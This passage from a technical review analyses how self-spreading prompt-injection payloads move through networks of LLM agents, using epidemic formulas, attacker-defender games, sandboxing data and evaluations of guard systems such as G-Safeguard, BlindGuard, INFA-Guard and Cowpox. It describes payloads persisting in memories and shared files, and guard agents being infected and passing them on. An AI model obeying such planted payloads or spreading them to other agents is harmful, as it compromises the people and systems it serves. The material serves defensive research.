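Here *I*\* is the number of infected agents at that balance, and *N* is the total number of agents. *k* is the number of peers each agent contacts per cycle, *a* is the attack's success rate, and *γ* is the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle. With five contacts, the Kimi-K2.5 success rate of 0.40 and 5% of infected agents cleaned per cycle, the infected share is 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%.

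| Infections cleared per cycle | Kimi-K2.5, success rate 0.40 | Minimax-M2.5, success rate 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% infected | 97% infected |
| 50% | 37% infected | 58% infected |

In the researchers' formula, cleaning alone reduces the infected share to zero once the cleaning rate *γ* is at least 1 − 1/(1 + *ka*), which is 67% for Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for Minimax-M2.5. Their conclusion that cleaning alone cannot prevent widespread infection is therefore broader than the formula supports. Staff are unlikely to find and clean that many infected agents by hand, but software that restores a safe copy of every agent could reach those rates without finding the infected ones. A sandbox that discards all changes has an effective cleaning rate of 100% per session.

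The effect of cleaning depends on the share of infections cleared per cycle of contacts. If an agent takes a day to contact five peers, a nightly reset clears every infection once per cycle, but if it takes an hour, the payload can spread for a whole working day before the reset. The same cleaning rate is more effective when agents have fewer contacts. At the average success rate of 0.63, with half of infections cleared per cycle, the formula gives 51% infected with five contacts, 15% with two, and an outbreak that dies out with one.

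The percentages deserve less trust, because the projection assumes uniform mixing, in which an infected agent is equally likely to meet any other agent. When 5% of infections are cleared per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, so the agent would meet about 100 peers, nearly all of them different. At a success rate of 0.40, it would infect about 40 of them. A real assistant may deal with the same five colleagues every day. It would infect an average of two in the first cycle and 1.2 more in the second, and could never infect more than five unless some were cleaned and then reinfected.

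Barriers between groups make a larger difference still. Suppose the 40,000 agents belong to 1,000 firms, with 40 agents each, and no content passes between firms. An infection that starts in one firm can reach at most 0.1% of the agents. If there are links between firms, how far an infection spreads depends on where those links are, which a model with uniform mixing leaves out.

Other errors make the projection too low. A network that averages five contacts per agent can still contain a hub with hundreds of readers. The success rate also excludes asymptomatic carriers, which spread the payload too. Kimi-K2.5 passed the payload on in 55% of trials, and using that rate instead of 40% raises the infected share from 37% to 48% when half of infections are cleared. But the test channels had no other traffic and no human observers, so the researchers expect slower spread in practice. The projection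 is useful for comparing cleaning schedules but gives little idea of how many agents a real outbreak would infect.

Cleaning also has to remove any summary or plan that an agent made from the payload, and any copies that other agents saved in their own memory. If the defender restores an agent but leaves its old summaries in a shared folder, the agent may be infected again when it next opens them. Yang and colleagues name recovery as one of the main unsolved problems for defences in this field.

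### When there is nothing to allocate

The game assumes that the defender can protect only some of the agents. That assumption fits a team of reviewers who can check five agents a day, but not a software setting that the defender can switch on for every agent at once. If such a setting stops the spread and has few drawbacks, the defender should apply it everywhere. The budget *k* then equals the number of agents, so the only plan that uses the whole budget is to protect every agent, and the defender gains nothing from finding the best hub.

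OpenClaw's sandbox is a setting of this kind, but hardly anyone seems to use it. *AgentWorm* reports on 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files collected from GitHub in April 2026. Of these, 51 controlled who could connect to the agent, three restricted command execution, and none enabled the sandbox. Controlling who connects gives no protection here, because the payload arrives in a conversation that has already passed that check. The paper also covers 393 templates for agents' personality files, 55% of which contained no security instructions.

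Only 14 of the configuration files came from active deployments, and none of those used a sandbox. With a sample that small, the true rate of sandboxing could still be as high as 19%, and companies that publish their settings may be less careful than those that don't. Inconvenience seems to be part of the reason operators go without a sandbox. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and downgraded to avoid it. The researchers recommend that frameworks ship with the sandbox on, so that operators have to deliberately turn it off.

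But a control that is easy to switch on can still make an agent less useful. A sandbox discards the agent's notes, its user's preferences and any half-finished work along with the payload. An agent that answers one-off questions would lose little, while a coding agent whose code disappears every evening would be useless. The *AgentWorm* tests measured attack success but not how much ordinary work a sandboxed agent could still do, so it is unknown how much the most effective control interferes with that work.

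Zha and Wang propose a narrower defence. It lets agents keep their working files and memories but checks them for outside content when an agent reads them back. It also seals configuration files, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and restricts risky actions after an agent has read outside material. They prove that no payload can complete the cycle of saving itself, returning and causing a risky action while these rules hold. The proof assumes that the software can still track outside content after an agent paraphrases it, which is hard to guarantee. They report that the defence blocked all their attacks and preserved ordinary work, but they have not published its overhead.

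Sealing the startup configuration alone would probably have stopped *AgentWorm*, but it would not be enough in general. Across three frameworks, Zha and Wang found 31 kinds of stored content that an agent could write and that could later return to its context. The software presented 26 of these as part of a current request. The 26 include lists of pending tasks, and an agent that cannot update its own task list would struggle to work unattended.

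Defenders therefore still have to choose which of the exceptions to protect. Suppose that 40 of a company's 1,000 agents need lasting files, and its staff can review the saved files of only five. The company can sandbox the other 960 and choose the five from the 40. There are about 658,000 ways to choose them, compared with about 8 trillion ways to choose five agents from 1,000. The company can leave the sandboxed agents out of the graph only if they don't pass payloads on within a session. Any that do have to stay in the graph, with a shorter active lifetime.

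Official advice similarly distinguishes controls for every agent from controls for some. At the end of April 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The US partners were the National Security Agency (NSA (2026)) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA (2026)). The guidance lists sandboxed infrastructure and minimal permissions among the prerequisites for using agents at all. It also recommends safe defaults, a way to roll an agent back to a known good state, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It describes filters on incoming content as only a partial mitigation.

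Isolation is more selective. The agencies recommend dividing systems into segments and placing high-risk agents in separate domains, and they put containment ahead of efficiency. They offer no method for ranking agents by how far an infection could spread from them. Their examples of risk mostly concern excessive permissions, such as a procurement agent that can approve payments. A defender who ranked agents by permissions alone could overlook the mail agent, which has no access to money but writes to ten other agents.

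## Choosing which agents to protect before an attack

The defender now knows which agents a single setting cannot cover and has to choose among them.

The game on a network of nine agents is small enough to solve by hand. Hub 1 exchanges messages with four workers, hub 2 with three others, and the hubs with each other. Infection can cross any link in either direction with probability 0.5, independently of the other links. The defender can make one agent immune, and the seeder has one entry point.

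### When the seeder can see the choice

Without protection, the attacker's best entry point is hub 1. An attack there infects hub 1 and an average of two of its four workers, for a total of three agents. It also infects hub 2 half the time, which adds an average of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 agents. The expected spread is therefore 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 4.25 agents, compared with 4 from hub 2 and just under 3 from any worker.

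| Protected agent | Seeder's best entry point | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hub 1 | 4.25 |
| Hub 1 | Hub 2 | 2.5 |
| Hub 2 | Hub 1 | 3 |
| A hub 1 worker | Hub 1 | 3.75 |
| A hub 2 worker | Hub 1 | 4 |

The defender should protect hub 1. Protecting either hub cuts the network in two, so the attacker starts at the other hub. If that is hub 2, the attack can infect fewer workers.

### When the choice is hidden

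Now suppose the defender picks one of the hubs at random to protect each day and the seeder knows only the odds, as in the earlier lottery. The table shows what each entry point yields, and the average when the defender protects hub 1 with probability 5/9 and hub 2 with probability 4/9.

| Entry point | Hub 1 protected | Hub 2 protected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Hub 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.39 |
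| A hub 1 worker | 1 | 2.25 | 1.56 |
| A hub 2 worker | 2 | 1 | 1.56 |

The seeder now does best by starting at a worker. An attack on a hub fails about half the time, but an attack on a worker always infects at least one agent, because the defender never protects workers. About half the time, the worker's hub is unprotected and can carry the infection to the rest of its group. The seeder loses little by starting one step away from an unprotected hub. With hub 2 protected, starting at a hub 1 worker yields 2.25, compared with 3 from hub 1 itself.

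The defender sets the odds so that the two kinds of worker are equally attractive to the attacker. If *p* is the probability of protecting hub 1, attacking a hub 1 worker yields 2.25 − 1.25*p* on average and attacking a hub 2 worker yields 1 + *p*. Raising *p* lowers the first yield and raises the second, and they are equal at *p* = 5/9, where both are 14/9, or about 1.56.

The defender can't improve on this by sometimes protecting a worker. A seeder who starts at a random hub 1 worker with probability 4/9 and a random hub 2 worker with probability 5/9 gets an average of at least 14/9, whichever agent the defender protects. Moving the protection to the workers would make matters worse, so finding later that every attack began at a worker doesn't show that the protection was in the wrong place.

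Hiding the choice lowers the expected spread from 2.5 to 1.56. If the seeder always discovers the day's choice, the expected spread with the same odds is 5/9 × 2.5 + 4/9 × 3 ≈ 2.72. Randomising breaks even when the seeder discovers the choice on about 81% of days, so it can be worthwhile even if the seeder finds out fairly often.

### When few agents read outside content

So far the seeder could start anywhere. Suppose instead that only one worker in each of the two groups reads outside content, and the seeder has to start at one of those two workers. Protecting an entry point seems natural.

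| Protected agent | Start at hub 1's outside reader | Start at hub 2's outside reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hub 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hub 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Hub 1's outside reader | 0 | 2.63 |
| Hub 2's outside reader | 2.75 | 0 |

If the seeder can see the defender's choice, protecting hub 1 is still best and leaves an expected spread of 2. Protecting an entry point leaves an expected spread of more than 2.6, because the seeder uses the other entry point and both hubs are unprotected.

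This advice reverses if the defender hides which agent is protected. Protecting each outside reader about half the time holds the seeder to 1.34, compared with 1.56 for randomising between the hubs. Because there are only two ways in, secretly protecting one of them stops about half of all attacks. If all seven workers read outside content, protecting one would stop only about one attack in seven, and the hubs would again be the better choice. A defender who could protect two agents would protect both outside readers, provided there was no third way in.

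### Solving larger networks

A table of every protection plan against every entry point has 81 entries for nine agents. With 1,000 agents and 50 to protect, the table would be too large to write down, and each entry would need an estimate of the expected spread. In *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-Based Domains*, Tsai, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) compute each such estimate by simulating 10,000 to 20,000 outbreaks.

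The double oracle method (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) avoids computing most of the payoff table. It starts with a few plans for each side and solves that small game. Two procedures, called oracles, then compute each player's best reply to the other's current mixed strategy. The method adds those replies to the game and solves it again, stopping when neither player has a better reply outside the small game.

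Suppose the small game for the nine-agent network already contains both hubs as protection plans and as entry points. The defender never has a reason to add a third plan, so the table shows only the seeder's additions. A worker entry means a worker chosen at random from that group.

| Entry points in the small game | Probability of protecting hub 1 | Expected spread in the small game | Seeder's best reply | What it yields |
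|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hubs | 6/11 | 1.36 | A hub 1 worker | 1.57 |
| Both hubs, hub 1 workers | 3/5 | 1.50 | A hub 2 worker | 1.60 |
| Both hubs, all workers | 5/9 | 1.56 | Any worker | 1.56 |

The method finds the solution using only two of the nine possible protection plans. The last column also shows the largest possible loss under each set of odds, so a calculation that runs out of time still produces a usable plan. A defender who stopped at the first row and assumed that attackers always start at hubs would have chosen nearly the best odds, but would have expected a spread of 1.36 instead of 1.57.

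Exact best replies take too long to find when the seeder has many entry points, so the seeder's oracle can use the greedy method from influence maximisation. Its 63% guarantee still holds when the defender randomises, because the seeder is then maximising the average spread across ordinary spread problems. But a greedy oracle may miss a reply that an exact one would find, so the overall method can stop too early, and the last column is no longer a guaranteed limit on the loss.

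Greedy choice is less reliable for the defender. Suppose an infection starts at an agent that writes to four others, A, B, C and D. A and B both write to the same ten workers, while C and D each write to a separate worker. Every contact spreads the infection, and the defender can protect two of the four. Protecting A alone saves only A, because B still infects the ten workers. Protecting C saves both C and its worker, so the greedy method picks C and then D, which saves four agents. Protecting A and B together would have saved twelve. Agent systems often contain such duplication, for example when two coordinators post to the same board, so the defender's oracle should at least try swapping pairs of agents.

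### When a simple rule is enough

These calculations may not work much better than protecting the agents with the most links. Tsai and colleagues tested simple and sophisticated methods in 2012, and again in the longer 2014 paper, on contests for the support of local leaders in Afghanistan. Both sides choose leaders to win over, and each side's influence then spreads through the network. The defender does not make anyone immune, so the nearest equivalent for agents would be a warning that they pass on to one another. The results are therefore better evidence about the methods than about which agents to isolate.

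The simpler oracle used PageRank, which ranks web pages by how many well-connected pages link to them. The more sophisticated one estimated how far influence would spread around each leader, ignoring very unlikely routes. Every combination of methods did about equally well on a copy of a real district network with seven village areas and a group of district leaders. Within each village, the leaders all influenced one another, so choosing a neighbour of the best leader was almost as good as choosing the best leader.

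In sparser networks, where a few nodes had most of the links, the PageRank defender did clearly worse. The sophisticated defender still did well, even when the calculation used PageRank to represent the attacker. This suggests using limited computing time to calculate the defender's replies. A team of agents that all read the same board probably needs less calculation than several teams joined by a few coordinators.

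The methods also differed greatly in speed. With three starting points per side and a 20-minute limit, the method using exact replies for both sides could handle networks of about 15 nodes, and the one using greedy replies about 100. With 20 starting points per side, the sophisticated method handled about 450 nodes and PageRank more than 1,000. In a test on networks of 80 to 240 nodes, all the faster methods reduced the attacker's influence by at least 30 to 40% compared with having no defender. The attacker in that test replied greedily, so a perfect attacker might have done better.

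Tsai and colleagues also found that the sophisticated defender randomised over many more nodes when contagion was weak. In the network of nine agents, if the link probability is close to zero, an attack infects little more than its entry point, so the hubs are no more dangerous than the workers. The defender should then protect each agent one day in nine.

The game that Jia and colleagues study is closer to the one here. They simplify the seeder's problem by counting only the entry points and their direct neighbours. This lets them add attacks to a small game one at a time, much as in the double oracle method, except that the defender keeps to a fixed plan. For larger networks they use a faster approximation, and for the largest they consider protecting only the best-connected nodes.

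On random networks of 64 nodes, their method did better than every simple rule they tried, even when the infection could spread beyond direct neighbours. Simple rules did about as well only in networks where a few nodes had far more links than the rest, presumably because it was obvious which nodes to protect. Tsai and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that PageRank did worst in networks of this type, but the defender in their study spreads influence of its own, and a good place to start spreading influence is not necessarily a good place to cut the network.

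One of Jia and colleagues' tests shows that simply protecting the best-connected nodes can leave a network more exposed than necessary. In a friendship network of 1,858 people, the defender could block 400 and the attacker had 30 starting points. When the method could consider only the 400 best-connected people, it blocked them all, and the attacker reached about 189 people. When it could choose 400 from the 639 best-connected, the attacker reached about 133, or 30% fewer, but the calculation took ten minutes instead of seven seconds. The defender blocked more than a fifth of the network, however. Few defenders could protect that share of their agents, and the gain might be smaller if they protected fewer.

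The rule of protecting the best-connected agents fails when those agents have many of the same contacts. For example, suppose a network has two departments of ten agents, and every agent exchanges messages with everyone else in its department. A liaison exchanges messages with two agents in each department. Those four agents have ten links each, while the liaison has four. If every contact spreads the infection, protecting one of the four leaves the other 20 agents exposed to a single attack, while protecting the liaison limits the attack to ten. A defender can guard against such errors with little computation by working out the attacker's best response to the rule's plan and to a few alternatives.

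Recent work covers much larger networks. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, use the double oracle method on simulated company networks of 10 to 10,000 devices. The attacker and defender act repeatedly with incomplete information, so even one best reply is a long series of decisions. A program learns these replies by trial and error, and at each step a filter limits it to the most promising devices, which is four devices in a network of 10,000.

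The filtered method had the highest average score at every network size. With 1,000 devices it scored 0.14 per device, twice as much as the same method without the filter. But each figure comes from only two runs, and the score averages the attacker's and the defender's results. The paper describes its model as a strictly zero-sum game, in which those results would cancel out, so the score is hard to interpret as a measure of security. The simulated devices are also ordinary computers with software vulnerabilities, and we don't yet know whether four candidates are enough when the attack is a message that any agent might read.

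### Agents of unequal value and lost work

Giving one agent a larger weight can change which agent the defender should protect, as in the office of sixteen agents. Suppose one of hub 2's workers can make payments, the seeder can see the defender's choice, and the defender is unsure how much worse that worker's infection would be than any other agent's. The table shows the largest expected loss under each of three plans.

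| Weight of the payments worker | Protect hub 1 | Protect hub 2 | Protect the payments worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

As the weight rises, the best agent to protect changes from hub 1 to hub 2, which is the payments worker's only link to the others, and then to the payments worker itself. Protecting hub 2 is best for any weight between 2 and 4, so the defender needs only a rough estimate of the weight.

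In *Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2020) give each node its own value and protection requirement. They consider only fixed plans because, they argue, attackers can usually find out how a defender has allocated its resources. Finding the best fixed plan is NP-hard, but a fast method can check whether a given budget is enough to prevent all damage.

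Their model also lets the defender move resources between neighbouring nodes once an attack begins. This helps less against contagion than against an attack on a single node, because if an attack on a hub reaches all its neighbours at once, a resource moved to one neighbour can't protect the others.

Protection also costs work, and a fixed budget hides how much. A defender can instead put both kinds of loss into one sum:

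$$\min_{D}\;\Big[\,a\,h\,\max_{S}\,\sigma(S \mid G-D) + c(D)\Big]$$

Here *a* is the chance of an attack during the year, *h* is the harm from each infected agent, and *c*(*D*) is the work lost in a year under plan *D*. Suppose *a* is 10% and each infection wastes 20 days of work. In the original network, protecting hub 1 lowers the expected spread by 1.75 agents, which saves 0.1 × 20 × 1.75 = 3.5 days a year. Protecting hub 2 saves 2.5 days. If the delays from filtering messages waste three days a year at hub 1 and one day at hub 2, the net saving is half a day for hub 1 and a day and a half for hub 2. Permanently isolating either hub would waste far more work than it saves.

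The double oracle method still works with this sum. The lost work depends only on the defender's plan, so it doesn't change which entry point is best for the seeder. The chance of an attack is much harder to estimate than anything else in the formula. If that chance were 50%, protecting hub 1 would save 17.5 days and be the better choice again.

Some attackers may want to stop agents from working together rather than infect them. *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017) describes the best attack and defence in terms of separators and transversals. A separator is a group of nodes whose loss breaks up the network, and a transversal is a set that includes at least one node from every separator. In the network of nine agents, losing either hub breaks up the network, so a defender who wants to keep it connected has to protect both.

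### When agents have different owners

The calculations so far assume one defender who cares about every agent. Agents that exchange files across companies, or between friends, have separate owners who each decide how much to spend. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, model this situation. The owner of agent *i* pays for a level of protection *q* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the agent is immune. The agent's chance of infection is then

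$$P_i = (1-q_i)\,\tilde{P}_i$$

where the last term is the chance that the infection reaches agent *i* at all. That chance depends on the other owners' protection but not on *i*'s own. An owner therefore gains from protection in proportion to how exposed the agent is, and ignores the infections that it would have passed on.

Suppose each of the nine agents in the network has a different owner, and an infection starts at a random agent. Hub 1's chance of infection is 4.25/9, or about 0.47, so fully protecting it would, on average, save its owner 0.47 infections and prevent about 1.72 across the whole network. If protection costs as much as one infection, the owner will refuse to buy it, although the group would gain. The other owners could solve this by paying for a little more than half of hub 1's protection.

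When one owner protects an agent, other owners also have less need to protect theirs. Once hub 1 is immune, a hub 1 worker's chance of infection falls from 0.32 to 0.11, and the worker's owner may decide to stop paying for protection. Acemoglu and colleagues call an agent a gatekeeper if an infection has to pass through it to get from one agent to another. When protection levels are low, an owner's spending depends on how well gatekeepers shield its agent, while the best amount for the group depends on how far that agent is a gatekeeper for others. Hub owners are therefore the most likely to spend too little.

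A deliberate attacker also gives owners a reason to protect too much, because protecting one agent sends the attack to another. Suppose both hubs and all seven workers are immune, and protecting a worker costs its owner a fifth as much as an infection. No owner will stop paying alone, because the seeder would then infect that owner's worker. Yet if all seven stopped, the seeder could infect only one worker, since the immune hubs would prevent any further spread. Together, the seven owners pay the equivalent of 1.4 infections to prevent one. Acemoglu and colleagues show that too much protection is possible in such cases, whereas earlier work had mostly expected too little.

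Owners can also shift the damage onto each other. Suppose one company owns hub 1 and its workers, another owns hub 2 and its workers, and only the second can afford to protect an agent. If it protects its own hub, the seeder starts at hub 1 and infects three agents on average, all at the first company. Protecting hub 1 instead would lower the average to 2.5, but those infections would all be at the second company, so it would choose to protect hub 2.

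A single owner who controls the links can choose the network's layout as well as which agents to protect. In *Attack, defence, and contagion in networks*, Goyal and Vigier (2014) model a designer who makes both choices before an attack. In many cases, the best design is a star with all the protection at its centre, although several hubs or separate networks are better under some conditions. A star isn't safe without protection, however, and it had the highest attack success rate of the five layouts in Liang and colleagues' experiments with unprotected agents. The design is also hard to apply across companies, since the owner of the centre would have to pay for everyone's protection.

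### What the literature has not yet combined

No published study seems to have solved a seeder-defender game with transmission rates measured in language-model agents, though recent work in such a new field is easy to miss. The games described above use assumed probabilities or model ordinary computer networks. The experiments that measured transmission between agents, such as *AgentWorm* and *Share-Borne AI Virus*, did not calculate a seeder's best reply to a protection plan.

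Existing game models of language-model security address different problems. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, surveys how game theory could guide agents that defend computer systems. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model an attacker who tries to persuade a single language model to break its rules over several turns. Their defender searches for variations on each prompt, because blocking one prompt does little if similar ones succeed. Their model has no network, but the same kind of search could help estimate a link's transmission probability against an attacker who rewords the payload.

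In a small system, an ordinary computer can test every way to protect a few assistants. With 30 assistants, as in the larger settings of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, there are 4,060 ways to protect three. Testing each against 30 entry points, with 10,000 simulated outbreaks per pair, would take about 1.2 billion short simulations. It is harder to measure the probability of infection across each link and then check whether protecting the chosen assistants has the predicted effect.

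The network of nine agents gives some idea of what measured rates would change. The rates per file from *Share-Borne AI Virus* were about 0.29 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.85 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Suppose each link carries one such file and all nine agents run on the same model. At either rate, the best probability of protecting hub 1 when the choice is hidden is

$$\frac{1+3p}{2+5p}$$

where *p* is now the transmission probability. The result is 54% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the defender would do almost the same thing in both cases. The expected spread is much more sensitive, at 1.25 and 2.30. If the seeder can see the choice, protecting hub 1 is best at any transmission probability above zero.

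The measurements matter more when the groups run on different models. If hub 1's group uses GPT-5.6 Luna, hub 2's group uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one payload works on both at these rates, protecting hub 1 leaves an expected spread of 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55, while protecting hub 2 leaves 1 + 4 × 0.29 = 2.16. Hub 2 is then the better one to protect, even though it has fewer workers.

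## Using agents as guards when guards can be infected

A guard agent is a model-based agent that screens the messages or behaviour of other agents. It can catch an infection and pass it on, whereas a protected agent in the game's basic form can do neither. The guard has to read every message it screens, and it may mistake a payload in one of them for an instruction. It therefore stays in the contact graph, with links from every agent it reads and to every agent it writes to. If it screens the whole system, it is also the largest hub.

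### What an infected guard can pass on

Suppose a guard reads the output of 41 agents and writes comments back to all of them. One of the 41 is infected. The guard adopts the payload 5% of the time, and each agent that reads an infected guard's comments adopts it 60% of the time. Through the guard alone, the infected agent causes an average of

$$0.05 \times 40 \times 0.6 = 1.2$$

further infections, even if the 41 agents have no links to one another. These infections come all at once. Usually nothing happens, but one time in twenty about 24 agents become infected together. If the 5% applies to each message and the infected agent sends ten, the guard's chance of infection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, and the average rises to 9.6.

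The guard may still do more good than harm. Suppose each infected agent would infect two others directly without the guard, and the guard stops 80% of the payloads it screens. Direct infections fall from 2 to 0.4, and infections through the guard add 1.2, for a total of 1.6. With these numbers, the guard increases infections if it adopts more than about 6.7% of payloads, and brings the total below 1 only if it adopts fewer than 2.5%. A single guard can become infected only once, so these totals describe the start of an outbreak. The defender should measure the guard's adoption rate separately, using payloads written for the guard.

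A guard that can return only a yes or no has almost no way to infect the agents behind it, because a one-word answer can't carry the payload. An infected guard could still approve every message or block healthy ones. The software has to enforce the limit by rejecting any other output. If the guard also writes its reasons in a log that other agents read, the infection can spread through the log. The guard should also start each check with an empty memory, so that one payload can't influence later decisions.

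*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the replies of agents that seem infected. The model reads the suspect reply and the messages that prompted it, and its new text goes to the agent's usual readers. The attacks in the paper's tests targeted the working agents, so the results don't show how often the rewriting model itself would adopt a payload. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an inspector that answers only yes or no when asked whether a reply is malicious.

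### Two guards in series

A defender might put a second guard behind the first. If each guard misses 20% of payloads and their failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. If the guards share the same weakness, every payload that fools the first also fools the second, and 20% get through. For two guards that each miss a share *m* of payloads, with a correlation *ρ* between their misses, the share that gets past both is

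$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With *m* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 12%. Guards that run on the same model are likely to be highly correlated, like any other agents that share a model.

Wu and colleagues tested the Cowpox inspector, which runs on the same model as the agents it protects, with one check and with three, flagging a reply if any check was positive. The results give some idea of how much repeated checks help. The last column shows what three checks would give if they were independent.

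| Error | One check | Three checks | Three independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2.8% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Missed attacks | 12.5% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

False alarms rose almost as much as they would have with independent checks, but misses fell much less than they would have. The error rates and the accuracy add up to 100% in each test, so both error rates may be shares of all replies, rather than false alarms being a share of healthy replies and misses a share of malicious ones. In that case, if half the replies were malicious, the inspector missed 25% of attacks with one check and 6% with three, compared with an expected 1.6% for three independent checks. A second guard of a different kind, such as a classifier built on another model, would probably catch more attacks than another check by the first guard.

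### Cutting off infected agents

Other guards watch the whole group and act once an outbreak has started. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program outside the agents. After each round of conversation, the program converts the agents' messages into numbers and feeds them to a graph neural network, which estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, based partly on the agent's neighbours. The program then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so they can't influence other agents in the next round.

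Wang and colleagues trained the detector on groups of eight agents and used it on groups of 20 to 80 without retraining. After three rounds, 23 to 51% of the agents gave wrong or malicious answers without the defence, and 0 to 12% did with it. But when attackers used malicious tools against agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku, the failure rate was higher with the defence in all four network layouts. In the star layout, it was 25% with the defence and 17% without.

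G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of attacks, which a defender may not have for a new attack. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains its detector only on healthy conversations. It simulates attackers by adding random noise to the numerical form of normal replies, and the detector learns to tell the altered replies from the normal ones. In use, the detector flags the agents that differ most from the group.

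Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard only on prompt injections, then tested it and BlindGuard on an attack on the agents' memories. G-Safeguard ranked an attacked agent as more suspicious than a healthy one 60 to 64% of the time, and BlindGuard did so 73 to 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On attacks it had been trained for, G-Safeguard ranked the attacked agent higher at least 94% of the time and was usually the better defence. BlindGuard also worked in larger groups, lowering the share of agents that failed after three rounds from 30% to 6% in a group of 20 and from 21% to 4% in a group of 50.

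In the main tests, the attacker controlled exactly three agents and BlindGuard always flagged three. With the same setting, it would cut off three healthy agents if there were no attack, and miss at least seven infected agents if there were ten. Its score could also fail late in an outbreak, because once most agents are infected, the healthy ones differ most from the group and BlindGuard might cut them off instead.

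INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of a healthy agent and uses the rewriting model to correct infected agents' replies. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for one round before the defence intervened. After three rounds, the failure rate was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also treated the infected agents. In tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents, INFA-Guard lowered the failure rate from 68% to 2%, compared with 13% for G-Safeguard. It also lowered the rate from 21% to 9% in groups of 20 agents and from 17% to 9% in groups of 50.

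The detector also assumes that an infected agent caught the infection from a neighbour. It removes the infected label from an agent that has no suspicious neighbours, is more than two links from any known attacker, and shows no clear rise in its estimated chance of infection. This reduces false alarms if the contact graph is complete. But an agent infected through a channel missing from the graph, such as the package repository in the Hugging Face incident, could look like a false alarm.

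### Spreading a cure

Cowpox is meant for defenders who control only a few agents. It counters Agent Smith, the image attack from 2024. In the simulation, agents meet in random pairs. One agent in each pair picks the stored image that best matches its recent conversation and sends it to the other, which saves a copy. The attacker designs an image that agents usually pick.

Wu and colleagues describe the spread without a cure by

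$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{\beta\, r(1-r)}{2} - \gamma\, r$$

Here *r* is the infected share, *β* is the chance that an infected sender infects its partner, and *γ* is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The first term is halved because only half the agents send an image each round. If *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the infected share settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. Otherwise, the outbreak dies out. For example, with *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1, the infected share settles at 75%.

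When the image reaches a Cowpox agent and the inspector flags the resulting reply, the agent creates a harmless image that scores higher in the selection. This cure spreads from agent to agent as the attack did, lowering *β* and raising *γ*. Wu and colleagues prove that the infection eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the attack converts cured ones.

The weakness of Cowpox is that a Cowpox agent must receive the attacker's image before it can make a cure, which delays the defense. If four of 128 agents are Cowpox agents and the attack is equally likely to reach any agent next, the first Cowpox agent it reaches is, on average, about the 26th agent overall. In the tests with four Cowpox agents, the infected share peaked at 55 to 78% and fell to about 3% or less by round 50, but 84 to 92% of agents had been infected at least once by round 32. With 16 Cowpox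 agents, the first would be about the eighth agent reached, and the peak fell to roughly 40%.

The game's expected spread counts every agent that becomes infected, even briefly, so four Cowpox agents barely reduce it. They would be more useful if harm builds up over time than if one infected session is enough to leak a file. Choosing where to put them also differs from choosing which agents to isolate, because a Cowpox agent should be where an infection is likely to arrive early. Tests with random pairs can't show how much placement matters.

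Ma, Yang and Zhang argue in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (May 2026) that a shared cure makes agents uniform, because they keep selecting the same image. They reran Cowpox and measured the variety of the selected images over 64 rounds. With Cowpox, variety was 41 to 60% of that in a system without an attack, compared with 27 to 29% when the attack spread unchecked. Wu and colleagues also list monotonous conversation as a limitation. In an office, the equivalent might be assistants that keep consulting the same harmless but irrelevant document.

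The foresight-guided defence that Ma and colleagues propose has each agent check itself for infection instead of using a cure. Before talking to others, the agent simulates conversations among four invented personalities using its own stored images. A healthy agent's choices and replies vary with the personality, while an infected agent keeps returning to the attacker's image. If an infected agent's behaviour has just changed sharply, the software deletes its newest image. Otherwise, the software repeatedly halves the image collection to narrow down the location of the attacker's image.

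In tests with 128 agents, the infection reached at most 5.5% of them over the whole run, and none in most settings. With Cowpox, it reached 95 to 100% in the same tests, a worse result than in the Cowpox paper. The attack may have been harder to stop in the rerun. In one setting that both papers used, the infection reached 95% of undefended agents by round 12, compared with round 24 in the Cowpox paper.

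In the runs with no infections, the software had removed the attacker's images before the first conversation, so there was no outbreak to contain. That result depends on the first infected agent running the check. The Cowpox paper considers an attacker who hosts that agent, and such an attacker could switch the check off. Every other agent has to run the check too, so the defender doesn't choose which agents run it, and the check roughly doubles the computing time. In a test on 1,000 agents, it removed 98% of the attackers' images but also about 19% of the healthy ones.

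### What the tests add to the game

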